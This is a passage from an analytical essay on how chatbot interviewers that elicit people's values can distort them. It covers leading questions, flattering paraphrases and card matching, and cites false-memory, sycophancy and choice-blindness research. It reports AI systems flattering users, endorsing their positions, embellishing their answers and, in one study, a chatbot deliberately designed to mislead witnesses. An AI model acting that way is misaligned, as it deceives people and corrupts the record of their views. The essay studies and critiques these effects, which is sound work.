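| Kind | Leading version | More open version |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposition | "When did you first realise you wanted him to love learning?" | "What do you want for him?" |
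| Suggested answer | "Why does the homework matter? Is it that you want him to feel proud of himself?" | "Why does the homework matter?" |
| One-sided choice | "Should ChatGPT help parents control their children, or understand them?" | "What should ChatGPT help this parent do?" |
| Closed question inviting yes | "Is it important to you that he feels listened to?" | "How much weight, if any, do you give to how he feels about it?" |
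| Evaluation of the previous answer | "What a caring thing to notice. What else do you pay attention to?" | "What else do you pay attention to?" |

A presupposition is easy to miss. The mother can answer with a date without having agreed that she wants her son to love learning, and to deny it she has to correct the chatbot. She can reject a suggested answer by saying no, but pride is a good reason, and accepting it saves her from having to think of her own. The one-sided choice looks fair because it offers two options, but few people want to choose control over understanding, and a mother who thinks control is sometimes part of caring for a child has no option that fits her view.

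A yes to the closed question tells the researchers very little, because hardly any parent would say that it doesn't matter whether their child feels listened to. Some people also tend to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence.

Evaluation belongs on the list, even though it is a remark rather than a question, because it affects the next answer. Once the chatbot has praised the mother for noticing the beetles, she knows what kind of answer gets praise. She may then give more answers like that and leave out her irritation.

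One turn can combine several of these. The question to Tom invited a yes, and it also introduced a subject he had not raised.

### When a probe becomes leading

Interviewers have to probe because a first answer can leave out what they need to know. Someone who writes "Abortion is murder" has not yet said what ChatGPT should consider when a frightened girl asks for advice. A probe is legitimate if all its assumptions come from the participant or the agreed topic, and if the participant could give an unexpected answer without first having to correct the interviewer. "Can you think of an example?" meets both conditions. "Can you think of a time when you put his happiness first?" assumes that the participant does put his happiness first, so it is legitimate only if she has already said so.

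MGE's question about the good behind a rule is a harder case. The chatbot might ask, "What is the good thing this rule protects?" This lets the participant name the good, but it presupposes that there is one.

For many rules this does no harm. The mother can probably say what her computer ban is for. But a Christian may oppose abortion because God forbids it, and may find it presumptuous to look for some further benefit. Another participant may think it wrong to lie to a dying friend even if the lie would do nothing but good. For these people the rule doesn't protect anything further, and saying so means rejecting the question. A cooperative participant will more likely name something, such as trust or dignity. The values card may then describe that benefit when the participant cares about a duty.

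Klingefjord and colleagues could reply that a person can cherish living in obedience to God, so it counts as a value under their definition. That seems right, but the participant would have to arrive at that value despite the question, because the rule doesn't protect obedience. The bias would also fall mostly on people whose morality consists of duties and commandments, so it would not average out in a sample meant to represent the United States.

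Asking what a rule protects is mildly leading because it assumes that the rule protects something, but this is easy to fix. The chatbot could first ask, "Does this rule protect something, or is it right to follow it regardless of the consequences?" If the participant says it protects something, the chatbot can then ask what. The same question can be leading before the participant has said this and harmless afterwards, so a list of approved wordings alone isn't enough to judge a question.

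### Human interviewers

Interviewers can influence answers without intending to. In *Contagious Bias in the Interview* (1929), Stuart Rice examined interviews in which destitute men in New York explained how they had come to be destitute. An interviewer who supported prohibition tended to record drink as the cause, while a socialist interviewer tended to record industrial conditions. The men's own explanations, as the two interviewers noted them, leaned the same way. Since the interviewers also wrote down the answers, it is hard to know how far they led the men and how far they heard what they expected to hear. (A chatbot interview at least leaves a transcript.)

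In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people a film of a car accident and asked how fast the cars had been going. The estimates varied markedly with the verb in the question, such as "hit", "bumped" or "contacted". In a second experiment, people whose question had used "smashed" were more likely to say a week later that they had seen broken glass, although the film showed none. The wording seems to have changed what they remembered as well as how they answered at the time.

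### False memories after a chatbot interview

Fifty years later, Loftus helped run a similar experiment with chatbots. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute video of an armed robbery at a shop, then randomly assigned each person to one of four groups.

Three groups answered the same 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which were misleading. One of these was whether there had been a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car". The robbers had come on foot. This question presupposes a car but is about a camera, so a person can answer it without thinking about the car.

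The first group filled in an online form. The second talked to a chatbot that asked the questions from a fixed script. The third talked to a chatbot that also commented on each answer, using a language model instructed to agree with the participant and reinforce what they had said. If someone confirmed that the camera was there, this chatbot might call the answer correct, add that the camera had probably recorded the robbers' vehicle, and praise the person's attention to detail. A control group skipped the questions. Everyone then took a memory test and repeated it a week later.

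| Group | False memories straight away | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot with a language model | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These are averages out of five possible false memories per person. (The paper sometimes calls 36.4% the share of users who were misled, but it is an average of 1.82 false memories divided by five.)

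The scripted chatbot and the online form did not differ significantly on the first test, so the chat window itself may matter little. The chatbot with a language model produced more false memories than either. It asked the same questions as the scripted chatbot, so the extra ten percentage points presumably came from its comments. As Loftus said in The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, "When you give people feedback about their answers, you're going to affect them." Presuppositions alone roughly doubled the rate of false memories compared with the control group, and evaluating their answers raised it further, although the second effect is less certain (p = 0.04).

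People in the language-model group were also about twice as confident in their false memories as people in the control group. Confidence in true memories was about the same in all four groups, so the chatbot did not make people more confident in general. A week later, the gap in false memories between these two groups had shrunk from about 26 points to 16 because the control group made more mistakes than before, not because the chatbot's effect had worn off.

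The researchers designed the third chatbot to mislead and told participants it was a police chatbot, which may have given it some authority. The experiment therefore shows what a chatbot can do when it asks misleading questions and approves of the answers, but not how often ordinary chatbot interviewers do this.

A follow-up, *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), examined discussion instead of questions. In the study, 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or misleading summary of it, others discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, and a control group did neither. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, each group had 36 people, and five of the 15 questions in the memory test concerned the false information. People who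 had talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and remembered the fewest true points.

According to the paper's abstract, the misleading summary increased false memories, but Hedrih says the increase was too small to rule out chance. Either way, the discussion misled people more than the summary did, which suggests that people absorb false claims more readily from conversation than from reading. However, the chatbot asserted false things during the discussion, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of leading questions.

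Chatbots can also help witnesses. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, some participants gave a first account of a mock crime to a carefully managed chatbot. When a human interviewer questioned them a week later, they remembered more, and more accurately, than people who had given no first account. In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, 78 children aged six to eight watched a video with scenes that someone could mistake for abuse. Either a human interviewer or ChatGPT then interviewed each child, with a researcher presenting ChatGPT's questions. ChatGPT and the human interviewers asked similar proportions of recommended question types. ChatGPT elicited less false information overall, but it also asked fewer questions, and the amount of false information per question did not differ. A language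 model can ask questions well, and the risk therefore seems to depend on how an interviewer asks and responds.

### Why a robbery is only a partial model

Chan and colleagues could count false memories because the robbers either had a car or did not. In a value interview, the assumption in a leading question is often unproven rather than false. There may well be a good thing behind the mother's rule. If her answer changes after the chatbot asks about it, researchers can't mark the new answer as an error, because she may have found words for an old concern, formed a new value or confabulated one. They therefore can't use the 36.4% to predict how many values cards a leading chatbot would get wrong.

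The effect on values could be smaller than the effect on memory. Participants saw a stranger's robbery once and had no stake in it, whereas a parent has years of experience with her own child and may reject a description that doesn't fit. The effect could also be larger, because someone judging a stranger's family quarrel may, as Fischhoff would expect, have no settled view to consult, while a witness who hesitates can try to picture the street again. Time also matters differently, since a suggested value may eventually become a person's own if she lives by it, but a false memory is still false after a week.

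One part of a value interview does resemble the memory experiments. MGE's chatbot can ask about a time when the participant lived by a value, and the participant could recall an event that never happened. Research with human experimenters suggests that people can form false memories of whole events in their own lives. In the original "Lost in the Mall" study, 25% of participants reported a false memory of getting lost in a shopping mall as a child, and in a larger replication 35% did. Chan and colleagues also cite a joint analysis of eight such studies, in which 30.4% of the 423 participants formed a false memory. The figure rose to 46.1% when the suggestion included details about the person's own life and participants were asked to imagine the event but weren't shown a photograph of it.

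Asking Tom to recall his son's eyes lighting up is much gentler. He may well remember a real moment. But the interviewer has told him what kind of moment to look for, and he may fill in the joy he felt at the time rather than remember it. A leading question can therefore both suggest a value and damage the evidence that the person has long held it.

None of these experiments varied how leading a chatbot's questions about moral or political views were. The Ohio State study found small shifts after AI interviews about politics, but these could have come from having to give reasons rather than from leading questions. Any estimate of how much leading questions affect value interviews is still a guess by analogy.

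### How often language models lead

Even a strong effect would matter little if language models rarely asked leading questions. In *SparkMe*, Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026) looked for such questions in interviews with 70 professionals about AI at work. Half the participants talked to SparkMe, a new system that plans ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue, and the other half talked to an earlier system, MimiTalk.

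They define a leading question as an interviewer's utterance that "introduces new content, embeds presuppositions, or evaluates the interviewee's response". This covers all five kinds in the table above. A language model then scored each question on a scale that the researchers took from earlier work on "clean" interviewing:

1. Strongly leading. The question suggests a specific answer, and the reply gives reason to doubt that the answer is the participant's own.
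2. Mildly leading. The question suggests a direction, but the reply shows no sign that the participant merely went along with it.
3. Contextually clean. The question introduces the topic or follows the participant's own logic.
4. Clean repeat. The question repeats or extends what the participant said and adds nothing new.
5. Classically clean. The question contains only the participant's own content or universal terms, in a standard clean form.

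The researchers merged the top three levels because they were so similar, which left a maximum score of 3. SparkMe averaged 2.958 and MimiTalk 2.973. Only five questions in the whole study received the lowest score. If nearly all the other questions that scored below 3 received a 2, roughly one in 24 SparkMe questions and one in 37 MimiTalk questions were leading to some degree.

These figures are reassuring for interviews about work, but they may not hold for interviews about values. Professionals know their jobs well and can easily correct a wrong assumption about them. The scale also separates strong from mild leading by how the participant replies. Tom answered with real feeling, and nothing in his reply suggested that the idea wasn't his, so the question that changed his account of fatherhood would count as mildly leading at worst. That is a poor way to measure induced confabulation,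 because the people who sincerely adopt a suggestion are the most affected by it. An average can also hide the damage if a single leading question introduces the value that ends up on the card.

The model's judgement is debatable. One of the two lowest-scoring SparkMe questions began, "It's interesting that prompt writing has become an important skill for you", then asked how this had changed the person's work. Anugraha and colleagues consider it largely open-ended. One of MimiTalk's three lowest-scoring questions was "Why do you feel that none of your tasks are suitable for automation?" That is a fair probe only if the participant has just said so.

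Five experts in qualitative or human-centred research were slightly less impressed. They read 20 of the transcripts without knowing which system had produced them, and rated how well the questions avoided imposing the interviewer's assumptions. SparkMe scored 3.75 out of 5 and MimiTalk 4.20, where 3 means the questions are generally clean but occasionally mildly leading, and 4 means they are almost always clean. With only ten transcripts per system, the difference could easily be due to chance.

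The same experts rated SparkMe higher than MimiTalk for the quality of its probing (3.85 against 2.70). In written comments, they said that SparkMe sometimes asked wordy, multi-part or heavily framed questions, whereas MimiTalk's were generally shorter and more neutral. An interviewer that follows up more actively has more chances to introduce ideas the person didn't raise. This trade-off between probing and neutrality would be worse in an MGE interview, where the chatbot has only a few minutes to get from a slogan to a list of things the person attends to.

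Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, studied how a fairly ordinary voice model conducts interviews when given an outline and only brief instructions. Their bot, which ran on a 2025 preview version of GPT-4o, interviewed 15 university students about their use of AI. Of its 428 turns, only 4.9% were probes for more detail or an example, while 27.1% were bare acknowledgements. The researchers did not measure how often the bot asked leading questions, and they treat their percentages as a snapshot of one version of the model.

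They report that the bot sometimes interrupted people, paused so long that they wondered whether it was still there, or, in one session, ended the interview while the student was still engaged. The problem most relevant to influence is that it asked several questions at once in 28.7% of the turns that contained a question, although its instructions told it to ask one at a time. Students tended to answer only the first, so the order of the questions helped decide which one got an answer. A chatbot might also fail to follow an instruction not to ask leading questions.

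Zhang and colleagues also noticed that the bot often evaluated what people said. They distinguish praising a contribution ("Those are great examples") from endorsing a position, and argue that only endorsement supplies a view the participant may not have settled on. The bot did both, often in the same turn. One student said the bot had "spun its own, I guess, bias".

In one exchange, a computer science student described how companies might use AI to train new employees. The bot replied that this "could definitely speed up learning processes", then asked about possible downsides. The student said there were many, including changes to people's jobs, and the bot said the student was right about that too. It approved of whatever the student said last, without pushing towards either side. Chan and colleagues had to instruct their chatbot to give this kind of approval. This may be harmless in an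 interview about AI at work. In a value interview, a parent who mentions discipline and then curiosity could hear the bot praise each in turn, soon before the card is written.

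## Paraphrases that flatter or improve the answer

Interviewers often repeat an answer in their own words before asking the next question, to check that they have understood and to show that they are listening. Counsellors who practise motivational interviewing, a method for helping people change habits such as smoking, do this routinely and call it reflection. *Generation of Backward-Looking Complex Reflections for a Motivational Interviewing–Based Smoking Cessation Chatbot* describes two kinds. A simple reflection restates what the client said, so that both sides can confirm they understand each other. A complex reflection links it to other facts about the client's life or feelings, which also steers the conversation. In *A Motivational Interviewing Chatbot With Generative Reflections*, a complex reflection can also be a guess. Both papers are about chatbots for smokers, so some developers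 already want a chatbot's reflections to go beyond what the person said.

Participants in a value interview expect to read their own views back, unlike smokers who sign up for help with quitting and can expect a push in that direction. The interviewer may instead give a sycophantic paraphrase, which flatters or improves what the participant said but is presented as simple repetition.

### Four changes a paraphrase can make

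Suppose the mother of the ten-year-old writes, "When he's lied about his homework, I take his computer away until it's done. I want him to pass, and I'm sick of arguing." Each paraphrase below changes her answer in one way.

| Change | Paraphrase | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting | "When he's lied about his homework, you take his computer away until it's done, because you want him to pass." | Her weariness has gone. |
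| Generalising | "When children lie about schoolwork, parents should take away their computers until it's done, so that they pass and the arguing stops." | A habit with one boy has become a rule for all families. |
| Raising the moral tone | "When he's lied about his homework, you hold him accountable until he has put it right. You're committed to his future, and you want peace at home." | The facts are much the same, but she sounds nobler. |
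| Dropping a condition | "You take his computer away until his homework is done, because you want him to pass and you're sick of arguing." | The lie has gone. |

She could say yes to any of these paraphrases without feeling dishonest. The one that leaves out her condition may distort her answer the most, although it is the closest to her own words and doesn't flatter her. She punishes her son for lying, but in the paraphrase she punishes him for unfinished homework. If the chatbot then asks what good thing her rule protects, the conversation will probably turn to diligence when it should be about honesty.

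Any paraphrase shorter than the answer has to leave something out, and the omissions can make a person look worse as well as better. If the chatbot had kept only "you're sick of arguing with him", the mother would probably have objected. She has less reason to object when it keeps only her hopes for him, so flattering omissions are more likely to go uncorrected.

### What therapists' reflections reward

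The psychologist Carl Rogers thought that therapists should follow their clients rather than steer them, and reflection was one of his main tools. In *Reinforcement and Nonreinforcement in Rogerian Psychotherapy* (1966), Charles Truax analysed recordings from one long course of therapy that Rogers had conducted. Rogers responded with more warmth and empathy when the client showed insight, for example, or spoke in a style similar to his own. The kinds of statement he favoured tended to become more common as the therapy went on.

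This evidence comes from a single client, and people in successful therapy may gain insight whatever their therapist rewards. But if Rogers steered his client while trying not to, an interviewer's good intentions are weak evidence of neutrality. Rogers also seemed to prefer his own style, and a chatbot that responds more warmly to answers phrased like its own could similarly teach participants to write that way.

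Motivational interviewing shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* analyses 66 sessions in which therapists talked with patients with schizophrenia about taking their medication. Patients usually spoke in favour of taking it after a reflection or question that pointed that way, and mostly against it after reflections that pointed the other way. To the researchers' surprise, affirming patients or stressing that the choice was theirs led to a neutral statement nine times out of ten. What therapists chose to repeat seems to have mattered more than encouragement. But therapists reflect what they have just heard, so a patient already leaning towards the medication would have prompted the favourable reflection and also given the favourable reply.

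### Easier to accept than to reject

Conversation analysts, who study recorded talk line by line, call such restatements formulations. *Formulations in first encounters* (Hak and de Boer, 1996) summarises John Heritage and Rod Watson's classic 1979 work on them. A formulation preserves part of what someone said, deletes part and transforms the rest.

One of Heritage and Watson's examples comes from a radio interview with a "Slimmer of the Year". She recalled a weekend alone at college when she "almost jumped in the river" because life no longer seemed worth living. The interviewer replied, "You really were prepared to commit suicide because you were a big fatty." She said yes and carried on, although the paraphrase had changed "almost" to "really were prepared" and made her weight the only cause of her despair.

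Heritage and Watson found that confirmations are "massively preferred", meaning that the way conversation works favors them, whatever people privately want. Agreement lets the talk continue, while disagreement casts doubt on everything the two speakers seemed to have settled and may imply that the listener wasn't following.

Hak and de Boer studied first interviews in Dutch mental health care and found no patient who flatly rejected an interviewer's paraphrase. In one interview, a counsellor told a woman who had trouble saying no to people that she was "subassertive". She answered with a bare yes, and the counsellor treated the label as settled from then on. Hak and de Boer think her yes shows only that she didn't object. Patients more often qualified their agreement when the counsellor paraphrased them in everyday language, saying when the description applied and when it didn't. A chatbot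 that uses plain words should therefore get more of these useful replies than one that uses technical terms.

Paraphrases can also build on one another. A man told his counsellor how relieved he felt after an outburst to his managing director. The counsellor said the tension had lifted because the man had started to disclose what was going on, and he agreed. The counsellor then asked whether this meant he was an introvert. "Yes, one hundred percent", he said. The label may have been right, but he reached it by agreeing to one paraphrase after another, and someone in a value interview might do the same.

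*Diagnostic formulations in psychotherapy* (Antaki, Barnes and Leudar, 2005) contains the human example closest to a value interview. A client said he wanted more freedom to go sailing, go walking and meet people, which he called simple stuff. His therapist replied that he was saying he wanted to fill the day with things he loved doing once he got his life sorted out. After half a second he quietly said yes. As Antaki and colleagues put it, the therapist found "an underlying psychological policy" in a list of pleasures. She also added the condition that his life needed sorting out first, which he had not said.

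People sometimes resist a paraphrase. Antaki and colleagues reprint an interview in which the interviewee had spoken of taking action wherever freedom was being abused. The interviewer took this to mean using the law against unions again. The interviewee replied, "Not necessarily against unions", and carefully explained the unions' proper role. The interviewee evidently saw how the interviewer's version would sound, and had a reason to care.

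All this evidence comes from conversations between people, and the researchers chose extracts to show how formulations work, not to count how often they mislead. The pressure to agree may be weaker with a chatbot, because participants needn't worry about hurting its feelings and can reread its paraphrase before they reply. But correcting the paraphrase still takes more typing than answering "yes".

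### Why language models may flatter

When people rate a chatbot's replies for RLHF, they tend to reward agreement. *PARROT* (2025), a benchmark for sycophancy, describes an early analysis by Sharma and colleagues of about 15,000 comparisons between two replies. Matching the user's beliefs raised a reply's chance of being chosen by about 6%, which is a small advantage in any one comparison, but training applies it across all of them.

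Early research on sycophancy looked mainly at whether models gave in on matters of fact. In *ELEPHANT* (2025), Myra Cheng and her co-authors study social sycophancy, which they define as excessive preservation of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the value people derive from their self-image. A model can do this by praising and agreeing with the user, or by avoiding anything that might challenge them. The benchmark covers four forms: validating users, answering indirectly, accepting the way they frame a problem, and siding with whoever is asking in a moral conflict. According to *PARROT*, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 10,404 queries and found that the models often endorsed incompatible moral claims.

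*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that, across 11 models, chatbots affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments, a total of 1,604 participants considered disputes with other people, including real ones from their own lives. Those who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship, and they trusted the sycophantic model more.

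These experiments concerned advice, and an interviewer with neutral instructions may flatter less. However, *SyPS* (2026) concludes that evaluations based on a single neutral prompt may underestimate sycophancy in real use. It tests how models respond to social cues in a prompt, such as confidence, distress or a wish for validation. People interviewed about their values on subjects like abortion or a difficult child will often express confidence or distress.

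### Agreeing with someone and embellishing what she said

A chatbot could agree with the mother by saying, "You're right to take the computer away." She could recognise that as the chatbot's opinion and ignore it. The chatbot could also embellish her answer by saying, "So you're teaching him how precious trust is." This paraphrase takes no position on whether she should have taken the computer, but it presents the embellishment as her own view.

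Existing benchmarks mostly measure agreement. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) lists the five behaviours that Cheng and colleagues originally measured: affirming the user's feelings, agreeing with the user's side of a moral conflict, hedging, avoiding direct recommendations and accepting the user's assumptions. None of these involves comparing a paraphrase with the original answer. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, mentions undue praise as a way for a model to keep a user's favour. This is closer to a flattering paraphrase, but a paraphrase can improve an answer without praising it.

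A good score on such a benchmark could mislead someone choosing a model for interviews. An adviser should sometimes challenge how a person frames a problem, but an interviewer has to record that framing, even where the model would put it differently. If the mother sees homework as a matter of obedience, a model trained to question users' assumptions might restate it as a matter of motivation, and this would raise its score on the benchmark. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens. A direct test would compare each answer with its paraphrase, checking for added claims, missing conditions and a higher moral tone.

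### A month of chat, turned into a list of values

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) studied what happens when a language model tells people what they value. Twenty participants chatted for several weeks with "Day", a chatbot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and was instructed to behave like a good friend. Day's instructions didn't mention values, and people talked about rodeos, dinner and their jobs, so these were not value interviews. Participants separately filled in a standard 57-item questionnaire, rating from 1 to 6 how well statements such as "It is important to them to be wealthy" described them.

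A language model then read each person's chats and filled in the same questionnaire on their behalf, with reasons written in the first person. Its ratings matched the participants' own exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. This was only moderately better than chance, since random ratings would have matched about 17% of the time and come within one point at most half the time. The model tended to overstate how much people valued autonomy and understate how much they valued tradition and power. Yun and colleagues think it probably picked up this bias from its training data. If a chatbot interviewer's paraphrases lean the same way, they would make a dutiful person sound more independent than she is.

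In a two-hour interview, participants compared two charts without knowing which came from their own answers and which from the model's. Fifteen preferred their own chart and five the model's. Participants could then read the model's reasons for each rating.

Many participants corrected the model. One woman had told Day that she existed "as if I'm embarrassed to exist", and the model rated avoiding shame as extremely important to her. It gave her a 6, but she had given herself a 3 and replied that she didn't really care what other people thought of her. A man who had given himself a 2 for wanting power over others rejected the model's 5. Another man, who had given himself a 5 for wanting to be wealthy, laughed at the model's 2 and said "It feels super forced", because the evidence for it included a cheap kebab he had eaten for lunch.

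Others accepted the model's version. One man had given himself a 5 for caring that his country is secure and stable. The model gave him a 2 because he didn't think about this, although the subject had never come up. When he read the explanation he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues call this automation bias, meaning too much trust in a machine's judgement. Earlier in the session, before he had seen the model's reasons, he had preferred his own chart. He knew the idea came from the model, so this isn't a clear case of induced confabulation. But it shows how a fluent explanation can make someone doubt his own answer about himself, even when the only evidence for the explanation is that he never mentioned the subject.

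Some changes of mind look like improvements. Two participants realised that they had misread questions on the survey, and one of them said she would have answered as the model did. A woman who had given herself a 5 for caring about nature, against the model's 2, thought the gap was fair, because she cared a lot but did little about it. (Whether that makes the 2 more accurate depends on whether a value is something people care about or something they act on.)

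By the end, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues stress that they measured participants' opinions of the model, not its accuracy, and that persuasive reasons may have won people over. All the participants could read the reasons, so the study doesn't show how many would have changed their minds without them.

### When people correct a paraphrase

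Defenders of paraphrase can reply that it exposes misunderstandings. An interviewer who never restates an answer may still misunderstand it, and the participant will never find out. Hak and de Boer describe a man who wanted to go back into hospital and told a psychiatric nurse that traffic and birdsong kept him from resting. The nurse remarked that there are birds everywhere, especially in the countryside, and the man agreed. In his report, the nurse wrote that the man was only pretending to be unwell. The nurse had never said this to the man, who therefore had no chance to dispute it.

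This reply is right, but it depends on participants noticing the errors and saying so. People in Yun and colleagues' study had already answered the same question themselves and could see the evidence behind the model's rating, two advantages they would lack in most interviews. The man with the kebab rejected a reading that some people would take as a compliment, probably because the evidence for it was so silly. But the man who gave way about his country's security had also answered the question earlier, so having an answer to compare with is not always enough.

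People also have more reason to correct a paraphrase when it makes them look bad. *Interpersonal style should be included in taxonomies of behavior change techniques* describes a counselling technique that uses this, called "overshooting", in which the counsellor exaggerates the case against change. The client, who doesn't want to seem that stubborn, may then argue for change. A flattering exaggeration gives people no such reason to object. The mother would quickly deny that she enjoys punishing her son, but she might let "you're committed to his future" stand even if she had mostly been thinking about the arguments.

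Yun and colleagues recommend that models build friction into their explanations by giving reasons against a conclusion as well as for it, admitting uncertainty and showing the passages they relied on. A chatbot interviewer could similarly quote the mother's words beside its paraphrase and ask what the paraphrase leaves out or overstates, since "Is that right?" invites a yes. It should ask this before its next question, because a correction becomes more awkward once later questions build on the paraphrase.

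Counsellors also use a double-sided reflection, which states both sides of a person's ambivalence. A counsellor might tell the mother, "When he's lied about his homework, you take his computer away until it's done. On the one hand you want him to pass, and on the other you're sick of arguing." This reflection leaves her less to correct because it keeps both her son's lying and her weariness with arguing.

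## Wording supplied by the model and what agreement to it shows

At the end of an MGE interview, the participant reads a card written by a language model and says whether it represents what she cares about. This endorsement is supposed to catch earlier mistakes, because she can refuse the card if the chatbot asked a leading question or dropped a condition from a paraphrase. If she approves the card, it enters the moral graph as her value.

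Klingefjord and colleagues have good evidence that participants approved of the cards. In the 2023 trial, 97% reached a card and 89.1% felt well represented, meaning they gave a rating of 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. But this shows that the cards were accurate only if people would have objected to an inaccurate one.

One result from the trial may seem to support that assumption. A language model rated how ideological each participant's first message was, based on slogans, strong judgements about other people's lives and attempts to persuade. People who opened with slogans answered the question "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" as favourably as everyone else, though they might have been expected to see the interview as a dishonest attempt to convert them. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the interview gets past the slogan to something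 personal.

But someone who opens with "Abortion is murder" has told the chatbot very little about what she pays attention to. The chatbot probably has to contribute more to her card than to the card of someone who opens with a story from her own life, and one would expect it to make more mistakes. If approval is just as high where mistakes are more likely, people may be approving cards for reasons other than accuracy. The trial can't tell these explanations apart. (The survey question is also a blunt instrument, because it covers values that participants only voted for.)

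### Cards from other people's interviews

Many participants approved a card that the model had drafted for somebody else. Klingefjord and colleagues explain how this works in an appendix.

1. After the chat, the system writes a card for the participant but doesn't show it yet.
2. It converts the card's list of attentional policies into an embedding, a string of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and searches for older cards nearby. It ignores the title and summary.
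3. A language model judges whether any of these older cards expresses the same value.
4. If one does, the participant sees the older card, and the system immediately asks how well it represents what she cares about.
5. If none does, her own card joins the pool for later participants.

Under the third step's strict instructions, two cards match only if people following either list would pay attention to exactly the same things and each person would feel that the other's card fully captures what they care about. The cards must also be about equally detailed, and both people would have to regard any remaining difference as an oversight to correct in both cards.

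The pool started empty, and the final graph had 85 values. About 485 people (97% of 500) reached a card. If each of the 85 values began as one person's card, around 400 of them, more than four in five, saw a card from another person's interview. This is an estimate, since the paper gives no count.

The matching is sensible because without it, hardly any two participants would share a value, and the cards in the graph would be unconnected. When the researchers checked the matches with participants afterward, 95% felt that the shared card represented them well. The researchers think they could raise this to 99%.

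However, these participants judged the older card without seeing the one the system had just written for them. Suppose the strict mother's own card was about honesty and listed moments when her son owns up to something he could have hidden. The system matches it with an older card about trust between parent and child. She reads the older card, finds nothing wrong with it and approves it. That card leaves out her point about owning up, and she never learns that the system had written one that included it.

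It would help to know how many people approve a card that the system has judged *not* to match theirs. The 95% approval rate would be impressive if only 20% did, but if 85% did, the matching would explain little of it.

### Choice blindness

Psychologists have studied how people react when their answer is secretly replaced and the replacement is shown to them as their own. Failing to notice the swap is called choice blindness. People who miss it often go on to give reasons for the answer they didn't choose, though none of these experiments was a value interview.

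In the first experiment, published by Petter Johansson and colleagues in 2005, participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice, but in three of 15 trials he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that participants failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time, and that 70% remained undetected after the experiment had ended. Some participants explained their choice by features that only the substituted face had, which can't have been why they chose the original. Others mentioned features that were missing from the photograph in their hand.

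Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave people a paper survey about moral principles and about dilemmas then in the news. They used a magic trick to reverse some of the answers, then recorded whether participants would endorse and defend the opposite of what they had said moments earlier. Participants didn't notice most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of the two made to their answers. Many argued coherently and unequivocally for the opposite view.

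A newer experiment used text written by language models. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recruited 50 people through Prolific for an ordinary RLHF task. They read a conversation, saw two AI replies side by side, and picked the better one. They then had to justify their choice on a separate page. For four choices per person, or 200 in total, this page showed the reply they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants detected only 9% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 detected none.

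One question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose the reply that explained the link with Venus. The next page showed the other reply, which called Lucifer himself a planet, and the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

The 91% of swaps that went undetected probably overstates how blind people were. Some justifications drew on the reply the participant had originally chosen, which suggests that they partly remembered it. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who never objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu points out that unreported awareness makes no difference to the training data, since a person who notices an error and keeps quiet supplies the same wrong label as one who doesn't notice. The same applies to Joan, who approves a card because she wants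 to finish.

According to Wu, people noticed between a third and a half of the reversals in the research on moral attitudes, a much higher share than for faces or AI replies. People seem to defend views they already hold somewhat better than judgements they have just made. In MGE, a parent probably already holds views on raising her son, but her views on how ChatGPT should advise a stranger are closer to judgements she has just made.

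Swaps can also affect people's later preferences. Wu cites experiments in which people carried a swapped preference for a face into later choices, and others in which secretly reversing people's stated political attitudes shifted their voting intentions. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that some studies found a stronger preference for the swapped option within seconds of the choice. Such a fast shift may not last, but even a brief one could affect a moral graph, because participants approve their cards and vote in the same sitting.

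Card matching is much milder than any of these experiments. The older card is supposed to mean the same as the new one, whereas Hall and colleagues gave people the opposite of their answer. MGE also asks participants directly whether a card fits, which invites them to say no, while the experimenters presented the wrong choice as settled and asked only for reasons. The experiments therefore don't show that 91%, or even half, of bad matches go unnoticed.

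MGE's participants are worse placed in one respect, though. Johansson's participants had seen the face they chose, and Wu's had read the reply, so they could compare the swapped version with the original. A participant in MGE has never seen her own card, so she can only compare the older card with her general sense of what she cares about.

The experiments also undermine the practice of checking endorsements by asking people why they approve. In Wu's data, participants' justifications for undetected swaps were about as long as those for their genuine choices and took about as long to write. A participant may therefore explain at length why a card suits them even when it doesn't.

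The Meaning Alignment Institute has planned a "synthetic" moral graph, but using language models as judges would bring its own problems. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had preferred a reply they had in fact rejected. Nine almost never accepted this, while the other six did so in 4% to 33% of trials. But under explicit pressure to change a preference, the median model gave way 91% of the time. Some models also seemed to catch the false claim only by rereading their earlier reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when it had given its choice without reasons.

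### Writing with a model's suggestions

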